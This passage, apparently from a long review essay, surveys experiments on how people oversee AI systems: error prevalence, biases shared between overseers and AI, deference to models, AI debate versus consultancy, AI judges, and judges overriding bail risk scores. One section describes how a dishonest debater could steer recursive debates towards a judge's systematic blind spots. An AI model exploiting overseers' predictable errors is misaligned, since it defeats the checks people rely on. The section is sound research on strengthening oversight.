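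The experiments with doctors described here don't establish that the same effect occurs when people check an AI that is nearly always right, though one might expect it to. A direct test would put the same wrong outputs into queues where 1, 10 or 50 percent of outputs are wrong, randomly assign overseers to the queues, and compare how many of those errors they catch. Schlicker and colleagues varied the error rate, but always by raising it as the session went on, so tiredness and falling confidence could also have affected the results. Checking an AI also differs from looking for tools in luggage, because the searcher knows what a tool looks like, while the next AI error may look nothing like the last. The contracting research that Wharton summarises predicts that people will check less carefully as errors become rarer because the effort is no longer worthwhile, whereas the prevalence effect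 can appear in people who are trying to find every target.

### Too much trust and too little

The radiology experiment seems to show too little trust in AI, while the physicians in the heart-sound experiment showed both too little and too much. In the first block, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the physicians were right 81 percent of the time, so they must have rejected between 10 and 21 percent of its correct answers. In the last block, they accepted 42 percent of its wrong answers.

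Both results could come from people who never changed how they used the AI. Suppose a physician accepts 84 percent of correct recommendations and overrides 58 percent of wrong ones throughout. She will be right 81 percent of the time in the first block and 58 percent in the last, matching the averages Schlicker and colleagues found. She will also do better than the AI in the two middle blocks, as the physicians did. Because her habits are fixed, she will seem too sceptical of the AI when it performs well and too trusting when it performs badly. Individuals may still have changed in ways that the averages hide.

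A study's findings also depend on what it measures. The radiologist who should have gone from 20 to 69 percent but stopped at 34 was clearly underusing the AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the typical radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a missed abnormality, so she should recommend a follow-up when she puts the probability of an abnormality above about 33 percent. She would therefore have made the same recommendation at 34 percent as at 69. In a study that recorded only recommendations, she would have appeared to follow the AI completely.

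The tasks differ too. The radiologists had an X-ray in front of them and years of practice, so they had strong evidence of their own that they could overweight. The physicians with the imaginary drug had only the AI's labels until results began to come in. People may give an AI too little weight when they feel expert and too much when they have no other evidence, even if they hold the same beliefs about AI in both cases.

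Feedback could bring both groups closer to the right level of reliance, but only if it shows whether the AI was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians, found that their trust matched what the AI could do in 11 of 57 studies, and lists feedback on the system's performance as one influence. The heart-sound physicians received no feedback, and the physicians with the imaginary drug received plenty, but their own treatment decisions made it misleading.

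The kind of error probably matters as well. An absurd output gives the overseer strong evidence against the system because she can be almost certain that she is right. A subtle error looks like a difference of opinion, and she may take it as a sign of her own weakness. Agarwal and colleagues compare their result with earlier research in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them err, so one conspicuous mistake might reduce trust in a good system more than a series of subtle mistakes reduces trust in a bad one. None of these experiments could test this, because none varied how obvious or how harmful the AI's errors were while keeping their number the same.

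## Experiments in which the AI's error matches the overseer's own view

An overseer can catch an error only if the output looks wrong to her. If a hiring program ranks a good candidate low, and she believes that people from his kind of school can't do the job, she will approve the ranking however carefully she checks. In the earlier example of a thousand outputs, an overseer who missed most of the system's errors because of her beliefs did more harm than good.

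The size of the problem depends on how often the overseer and the AI are wrong about the same cases. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong, while the overseer would get 200 wrong on her own. She can spot the AI's errors only on questions she would have answered correctly.

| | AI errors she could spot | Cases where she and the AI disagree | Share of disagreements in which she is right |
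|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 80 | 260 | 31% |
| She shares half the AI's errors | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| She shares all the AI's errors | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The middle row requires a correlation of only 0.25 between her errors and the AI's. The more their errors overlap, the more often they agree, from 740 cases in the top row to 900 in the bottom row. She would probably take this agreement as a sign that the AI is reliable, and her employer might take it as a sign that she is reliable. But in the bottom row her review is worthless, because every override would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

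People and AI systems make some of the same errors in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of items. Using the human answers on exactly those items would have raised the AI's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, but simply combining the two sets of judgements raised it by 0.4. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in predicting the results of social-science studies, and more strongly correlated in predicting future events.

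Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks and found considerable room to do better by combining people and AI. But on average, the methods they tried improved little on the better of the two alone. People with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose.

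### Advice that fits a hunch or a stereotype

An overseer might also trust advice more because it matches what she already thinks. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested this with 124 Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023). The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, they chose between two places where they could try to cut off the suspects' escape, and an AI recommended one of them. Interviews with other officers had shown which place fitted police experience. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually flee in fast cars.

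Officers trusted the AI more when its recommendation fitted this experience, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explaining the recommendation made no detectable difference. Each extra point of trust in a recommendation was associated with about 28 percent higher odds of following it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers follow advice that confirms what they already thought, but the effect that comes from trust is small. A recommendation that fits an officer's experience increases trust, and trust makes the officer more likely to follow it. Combining the estimates for these two steps gives an increase of about 10 percent in the odds of following the recommendation, for example from a 50 percent chance to about 52 percent. Officers may also follow such advice for other reasons, since one who goes to the motorway on the AI's advice might have gone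 there anyway. The researchers had a group that received no recommendation but left it out of the analysis because it wasn't relevant to their hypotheses. Comparing the other officers with that group would show how often the AI changed a decision. The scenarios also had no established right answer, so the experiment can't show whether officers missed more errors when the advice fit their experience.

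Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Selten and colleagues build on, call this pattern selective adherence. In their experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened with the human expert's predictions too, so the stereotype seems to have mattered more than any belief about algorithms. Telling participants how accurate the algorithm was might therefore have done little to protect those teachers.

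### Fair and discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were shown twelve pairs of these people and chose one from each pair, as if hiring them or lending to them. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

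About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality among its inputs, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the two AIs, but neither had much influence. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely above chance. A moderate difference between the fair and the generic AI would be hard to detect when both had so little influence. Most professionals would have earned more by following either AI every time.

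Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. A shared bias can't explain why the generic AI's discriminatory advice had an effect, because the advice ran against what professionals did on their own. The nationality results fit a shared bias better, because professionals who decided alone already favoured Germans, and the fair AI did not reduce this.

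Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. They also found that professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with either AI as without one. These findings can both be true if the effects of preferences and advice add up. Suppose that, without the AI, a professional who prefers men chooses the man 55 percent of the time and one who prefers women chooses him 45 percent of the time. If the AI's advice adds 5 points for everyone, those figures rise to 60 and 50 percent. The first professional agrees with the AI more often, but the advice has the same effect on both. On this reading, advice did not influence professionals more when it matched their preferences, though the worst discrimination still occurred when the advice and their preferences favored the same gender.

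German and Italian professionals each preferred applicants from their own country. These preferences could be beliefs or values. The professionals may simply have wanted to favour their compatriots, but if each group thought its compatriots would add numbers faster, at least one group was wrong.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why the warning about discrimination didn't make them more resistant. They could tell their own biases from those of their employer and of society, but they saw themselves as their employer's representatives and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's softer qualities, and they asked for feedback on past decisions and clearer guidance on when to override. Thirteen volunteers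 can't show how common these attitudes are, but a professional who holds them could recognise discriminatory advice and still approve it.

In another hiring experiment, people followed the AI far more often. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with simulated AI systems that favored applicants of a particular race. Participants followed even a moderately biased system up to 90 percent of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that people without AI chose applicants from the different groups at equal rates. So people can follow a biased AI even when their choices without it show no such bias.

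Human judgement can also improve on a biased system. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used data from a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than those the AI produced alone, especially when the recruiters deliberated more. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only a few facts about each applicant, so they had less to deliberate about.

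### An AI with the opposite bias

If a shared bias hides errors, an AI with the opposite bias might help to correct them. *Effective but untrustworthy* (Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa, 2025) shows how, using a model in which a person averages her own estimate with the AI's, giving more weight to the more certain of the two. Suppose an image is 50 percent dark, but she thinks it is 60 percent dark. If she and the AI are equally certain, an accurate AI that reports 50 moves her estimate to 55, while an AI that reports 40 moves it to the correct answer, 50.

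How much opposing bias she needs depends on how sure she is. If her estimate has twice the AI's standard deviation, the AI should report 47.5 percent. If her standard deviation is 2 and the AI's is 5, it should report −12.5 percent, which is impossible. Opposing bias may therefore be unable to correct the people who most need correction.

The researchers then tested 512 people in Japan. Participants looked at pictures of dark and light tiles that stood for a patient's cells, and called a picture "positive" for a disease if they thought more than half of it was dark. They judged 82 pictures alone, 82 with an AI's verdict beside each one, and 82 alone again. Most participants said "positive" too readily. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five AIs, which differed in how dark a picture had to be before they called it positive. The table gives results for the hardest pictures,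 which were 43 to 53 percent dark. The second column follows from the AIs' cut-offs if a picture that is exactly half dark counts as negative.

| AI says "positive" above | AI's accuracy | Point at which participants switched to "positive" | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% dark | 27% | 44.3% | 51% |
| 45% dark | 55% | 46.2% | 62% |
| 50% dark (accurate) | 100% | 48.0% | 76% |
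| 55% dark | 73% | 49.4% | 74% |
| 60% dark | 73% | 49.2% | 70% |

Participants' switching point came closest to the correct 50 percent with the AIs that said "positive" too rarely. Participants were most accurate with the accurate AI, but its lead of 2 points is too small to mean much with about a hundred people in each group. The two groups whose AI shared the common bias had scored about 65 and 70 percent on their own, and both did worse with the AI.

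Participants may have done better with the opposing AIs partly because those AIs gave better advice on the hardest pictures. These included more negatives than positives, so an AI that called them all negative was right 73 percent of the time, while one that called them all positive was right only 27 percent of the time. A range centred on 50 percent would separate the effect of better advice from the effect of opposition. The most striking result may be that participants gained so little from an AI that was always right, scoring 76 percent with it and 71 percent after it was gone. Those who used the moderately opposing AI scored 74 percent with it and 72 percent afterwards.

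The more a participant had overestimated the dark area at the start, the more they trusted an AI that also overestimated it, and the less they trusted one that underestimated it. The correlations ranged in size from 0.41 to 0.51. Trusting an AI that shared their bias was an understandable mistake, because participants did not learn the right answers between pictures and could judge the AI only by whether it agreed with them.

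Trials with politically slanted assistants had a similar result. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations than people with a neutral one. The benefits were larger when the assistant's views opposed their own. But participants underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones. This misjudgement disappeared when they used two assistants, one on each side of their own political position.

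A slanted assistant may affect people differently from the tile-judging AI. A person who argues with an assistant has to think about why she disagrees, whereas a verdict alone can only move her answer one way or the other, and whether that helps depends on her initial answer. In the experiments in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Republicans and Democrats discussed political topics and divided a budget with liberal, conservative or neutral language models, without knowing about the slant. The slanted models influenced their decisions, but the tasks had no correct answer, so the influence can't be counted as an improvement or an error.

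### Should organisations pair opposite biases?

These results suggest that an organisation could choose overseers, or an overseer and a system, with opposing biases. The case is stronger for pairing two overseers. Suppose a hiring system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, half against men and half against women. Each overseer notices 80 percent of the errors that contradict her beliefs and 20 percent of those that fit them, and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct decisions. One overseer alone notices 50 errors. If their checks are otherwise independent, two overseers who share a bias notice 66 errors between them, while two with opposite biases notice 84. Either pair also flags 171 correct decisions, so someone still has to settle which flags are justified. If a decision changes only when both overseers object, the pair with opposite biases corrects only 16 errors.

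Deliberately slanting the system is riskier. In the political trials, the result was the person's own answer, which the assistant helped her reach. In oversight, the system's output takes effect unless somebody stops it. Suppose an ordinary system makes 100 errors and the overseer notices half, while a system slanted against her beliefs makes 150 and she notices 80 percent. If she checks everything, she misses 50 errors with the ordinary system and 30 with the slanted one. If she checks only a fifth of the outputs, 90 errors get through with the ordinary system and 126 with the slanted one.

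Producing the right slant may also be hard. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* tested instructing language models to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the human's reasoning or their own, and to rely on different information. Only contrarian reasoning, and only on the social-science studies, removed the positive correlation between the models' errors and people's. The designer must also measure the overseer's bias before choosing a slant, and Shirasuna and colleagues leave open how much data that would take.

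Telling overseers about the slant could weaken its effect. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message that the model was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. But if an organisation kept quiet about the slant to preserve its effect, it would give its overseers a false belief about the system they are supposed to check.

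Somebody must also decide what counts as bias. In the tile experiment, anyone could find the right answer by counting the tiles. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, removing gender and nationality lowered the hiring AI's measured accuracy from 91 to 85 percent, though the researchers had no separate set of applicants to confirm these figures. An employer who cared only about predicted performance might call the fair AI distorted, while a court might call the generic one unlawful, so they would choose different overseers to balance the AI. On political questions, whoever defines the neutral point decides which views need correcting.

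Finally, an AI biased against the overseer's usual error does harm when she hasn't made that error. If the overseer in the averaging model correctly estimates 50 percent, the AI that reports 40 to offset her usual error moves her to 45. Something similar happened in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where professionals who tended to favour women used an AI that strongly favoured men, and their decisions discriminated against women. Decisions made with the AI that ignored gender came closer to equal treatment.

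## Experiments with evaluators who cannot check the answer themselves

The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, and anyone patient enough could have counted the dark tiles, but many overseers cannot check an AI system's answers themselves. A manager may know too little law to judge its reading of a contract, and even an expert may be unable to follow a very long proof. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

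One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Its supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge can pick the right answer without being able to work it out. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. They usually pick the consultant's side at random, so it is wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, judges answered questions about a science-fiction story that only the AI systems could read.

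A judge may trust the AI system too much, or she may already hold a false belief about the subject, for instance that nobody can take a picture of a black hole. Debate, in which two copies of the same AI argue opposite sides, directly addresses only the first problem, because trusting the AI gives her no reason to prefer either side. But if she already believes the wrong answer, one of the debaters will be arguing for it.

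### Deferring to a system that is usually right

In an early test of scalable oversight, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed those conversations and offered a less favourable explanation: participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On factual questions, people who got the right answer had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who got the wrong one (5.6). Those who sent none were the most accurate.

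This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 percent of the questions, and the model gets 60 percent right. If her knowledge is unrelated to the model's, she will get 30 percent right herself and 60 percent of the rest by copying the model, for a total of 72 percent. If the model already knows everything she knows, she will only match its 60 percent. In neither case has she caught an error by examining the model's reasoning.

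The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern didn't appear for questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. This fits the explanation, because hardly anyone could have known those answers already.

The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes an experiment on topics most people know little about. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered once alone and again after talking to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from March 2023. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. This was true, since exactly three of its direct answers to each person's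 four questions were correct.

Participants were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent of the time after talking to the model. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had copied its direct answers. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer being correct rose by a factor of 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. So they could somewhat distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they still became more confident in the wrong ones.

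The four-point shortfall is the net result of two larger effects. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, but the averages imply that they incorrectly answered about 103 of the 576 it had got right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had drawn contradictory statements out of the model or pieced the answer together from several replies. As Recchia and colleagues point out, looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

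Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. Their odds moved towards the model's own answer by a factor of 2.9, compared with 5 for the others. They were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though this finding was exploratory. Their overall accuracy did not improve detectably more than the other group's. The probabilities they gave were less accurate, probably because they had less confidence in a model that was usually right. This loss of accuracy may be acceptable for an overseer whose main job is to catch rare, serious errors.

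The participants were not mistaken about the model's overall error rate. Someone who knows only that a system is right 75 percent of the time should be 75 percent confident in each of its answers, including the wrong ones. To tell the right answers from the wrong ones, she needs evidence about the particular question. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people time to look for it.

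### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

For this experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and paid them $17.50 a question to work on 48 questions over several weeks. The AI was gpt-4-0613, an OpenAI model from June 2023, which again got 75 percent right. Participants gave their probabilities before seeing its answer, after reading the answer and its reasoning, and after about 20 minutes of online research without generative AI.

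Participants' confidence in the AI's answers rose after they read them and rose again after the research, even for the 12 questions the AI had got wrong. Some increase is reasonable when a search turns up no problems. Suppose that 20 minutes of searching exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts at 75 percent and finds nothing should move to 79 percent. She will do this for four out of five wrong answers, but her confidence in the fifth will fall to zero, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75 to 63 percent. The participants' average rose instead, so they must have read too much into what they found or found misleading evidence.

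Their written explanations point to the first problem. Several said they had become more confident because they found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that the "AI answer aligned with my research". Much of what they could confirm may have been irrelevant to the question. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, which according to the AI meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. A participant could confirm that the opening words meant "At the funeral, I" and trust the AI more, even though both options began with those words.

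Half the participants got a list of things to research, written by the same AI to help them check its answer. For the Lojban question, the list included the two words that mattered, but also the opening words. On questions the AI had got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. People with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent without it. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The gap disappeared among the other 39, who got different instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but research still increased their confidence in wrong answers.

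Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias from seeing the AI's answer first. This is plausible, but no randomly assigned group did the research without seeing an answer, and 12 wrong answers are a small sample. The AI may have got some of those questions wrong because of misleading material online, in which case the same material could have misled people who had never seen the AI's answer.

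Ten people who weren't part of the randomised comparison worked without any AI and were right 73 percent of the time. Two of them were more accurate than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two were less accurate than nearly all of the 106. Accuracy varied much less among those who had seen the answers, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 among the ten who worked without AI. This suggests that most of those who saw the answers adopted the same ones. Ten people are too few to show whether the AI held back the best researchers, which matters to organisations that rely on a few excellent checkers.

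### Judges with opposing views of COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had opinions about the subject. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked both groups to judge whether specific claims were true. Judges could question copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to relevant sources, during three rounds of debate or consultancy. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side.

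| Judges' general views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gains reported in the paper's summary, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. The mainstream figure is so large mainly because consultancy made those judges less accurate. The difference for sceptics could easily be due to chance.

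Debate did not correct mistaken judgements more often than consultancy did. The reported figures imply that judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one in about 45 percent of debates and 46 percent of consultancies. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 percent of debates but in 31 percent of consultancies, so the second debater helped mainly by keeping judges from being persuaded to give up a right answer.

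The judges' general views also had little effect on their accuracy before the debates. Mainstream judges began only about two points ahead of sceptics, because a mainstream outlook doesn't settle narrow factual questions. Someone who believes that masks work may still be unsure whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Debate helped sceptics as well as others, but since most sceptics' initial judgements were correct, the experiment is weaker evidence about whether debate can overcome a strongly held false belief.

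### Why half the judges should start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave false beliefs more opportunity to affect judgments. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of specific claims that fitted them. For example, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also believe that the United States only funded exploratory research on them in the 1970s. In fact, it banned supersonic passenger flights.

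About half the participants started with the false general belief, and about half of their specific answers were wrong. With this even split, researchers can see both the mistakes that a debate corrects and the right answers that it overturns. There would have been few mistakes to correct if nearly everyone had started with the right answer, and if nearly everyone had started with the wrong one, anything that changed people's minds, even confusion, would have looked like an improvement.

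The experiment involved 507 people, most of whom read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. The p-values below are adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants did | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
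| Read a debate before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The p-value of 0.028 is moderate evidence that debate helped. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The starting score was unusually low. If all 92 had guessed both times, about 46 would have been right the second time, so part of the gain could be due to chance. The final score has a 95 percent interval of roughly 47 to 68 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

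Two other groups also answered the same question before and after a debate. Including their results makes it more likely that the gain is real, but also suggests that it is smaller. Accuracy across all three groups, about 324 people in total, rose from 48 to 59 percent. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker, because their final scores in the table differ by 9 points, with an interval from about −6 to 24.

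The benefit may also have carried over to related questions, as Carro and colleagues suggest, but their experiment doesn't establish this. People who answered a different question after the debate did about as well as those who answered the same one. However, the interval for that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, and the score of 58.4 percent was not significantly above chance.

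### Voting and discussion

The most accurate way to combine human judges' answers was weighted voting, which gives more weight to more confident judges. Group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent after the debate (p = 0.028). Carro and colleagues calculated this result by regrouping answers from people in the conditions they had already analysed, so it isn't independent support for debate.

Voting also exaggerates changes in individual accuracy. In the pool the groups were drawn from, about 47 percent of individuals were right before the debate and 61 percent after it. A majority vote of three independent people with those chances of being right would be correct about 46 percent of the time before and 66 percent after. The gain grows from 14 points for individuals to 20 for groups because a majority vote is less accurate than the individual voters when they are usually wrong and more accurate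 when they are usually right. An organisation that uses votes therefore has to know whether its reviewers are right more than half the time at the start.

Discussing the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes after reading it had no detectable benefit. People who did so went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. The debate had already given them arguments for both sides, so they may have had little new to tell one another.

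### AI models as judges

Companies would like AI models to do much of the judging, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues tested several models as judges of the same debates. Without assigned beliefs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent (a change that could be due to chance), and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models started far ahead of the human judges and stayed ahead. The paper's title calls the judges "weaker" because they are weaker than the debaters. They had probably learned many of the answers in training, so they had little to learn from the debates.

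The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 percent before the debate to 8 percent after it. With a true belief, it rose from 91 to 93 percent. Each version seems to have used the debate to confirm what it already believed. But the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, and also to change their minds if they saw strong reasons, so part of the effect may come from following instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted differently, improving from 4 to 20 percent with a false belief.

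Adding AI judges helped little, as one would expect when judges make the same errors. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. In three-judge panels without that requirement, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a lone judge with the wrong answer. But in panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. The researchers had also given those judges different demographic profiles, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, the best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

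### A judge whose mistakes are predictable

All these figures are averages over questions the researchers chose. But an AI that wanted to win a debate dishonestly would look for questions the judge is wrong about. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win.

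Recursive debates could give a dishonest debater many chances to find a question the judge reliably gets wrong. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, explains that the debaters in a recursive debate break a complex problem into simpler subproblems. Suppose a judge answers 95 percent of simple questions correctly. If her errors are random, steering the debate towards any particular question gives a dishonest debater only a 5 percent chance of winning. If she always gets the same 5 percent wrong, a debater who knows which ones can steer the debate to one of them and win every time. Her average accuracy is the same in both cases. When a system also learns from her verdicts, training can teach it to steer debates towards her errors without anyone intending it.

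Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury with varied members may reduce the risk. If three judges each have blind spots on 5 percent of questions, and those blind spots are unrelated, a majority will be wrong on only about 0.7 percent. A debater could still exploit those questions, and there will be more of them if the judges have the same education or training data. The mixed AI panels give this proposal some support. But Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters a claim to defend, so nobody has yet shown that a varied jury can withstand a debater that searches for its blind spots.

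### How far the experiments agree

Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from helping people check an AI, while Rahman and Carro and their colleagues found that debate helped. These results are compatible because the experiments used different baselines. Debate was compared with a consultant that argues for a random side, which is right half the time, so a judge who trusts it will do badly. Recchia and colleagues' AI gave its own best answer and was right three times in four, so trusting it was already a good strategy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who were simply given a leading model's honest best answer.

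The judges in the debates also didn't know which side the AI would have chosen for itself, though evaluators in real oversight often would. An evaluator asked whether a system is safe can guess that the system will claim to be, and if she thinks it is usually right, she may lean towards that answer before the debate begins. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. The part of their first experiment that gave participants arguments for both sides comes closest to testing it, because those participants could also ask the model for its own view. They deferred less but were not detectably more accurate overall. Telling judges which debater is defending the AI's own answer would be a more direct test.

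The benefit of debate also depends on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate could beat consultancy when debaters brought out evidence from a hidden text, but that its advantage was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. This may partly explain the conflicting results on AI judges. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where the debaters could cite sources, AI judges with human-like profiles reached 78.5 percent accuracy after debate, well above the human judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker AI judge gained more from an extra round of debate than a stronger one did, perhaps because it could not solve the problems itself and had to rely on the arguments. Debate seems better at giving judges facts they lack than at changing beliefs they already hold.

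### What questions with known answers cannot show

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure accuracy, so these experiments used questions that somebody could check, even though the judges couldn't. Scalable oversight is meant for work that nobody can check, where the arguments may be longer and the important errors harder to describe. Choosing between two short statements also leaves out much of an overseer's job, such as noticing that neither is right or that the question is badly posed.

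The answer key can also be wrong. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and did not have experts verify them. One statement they labeled true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ, so a well-informed judge might reject it and lose a point.

The same problem is more serious when a whole field is mistaken. The AI will have learned the mistake from the field's publications, the judge may have learned it at school, and the researchers will have copied it into the answer key. If a debater persuaded the judge of the truth, the researchers would record the result as a failure of debate.

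## Records and inquiries from systems in use

Researchers who study oversight of systems in use usually start from a log. It contains the system's output, the overseer's decision and sometimes what happened next, but seldom what the overseer believed.

Records of outcomes are incomplete too, because an override often prevents the event that would show whether it was right. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the override.

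### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The law allowed judges to consider only that risk. They detained 12 percent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

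The method relies on the court having assigned defendants to judges by shift. Judges working comparable shifts therefore saw similar people, but some released far more of them than others. When a judge releases almost everyone, the misconduct rate among the people she releases is close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. They estimated that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if all of them had been released.

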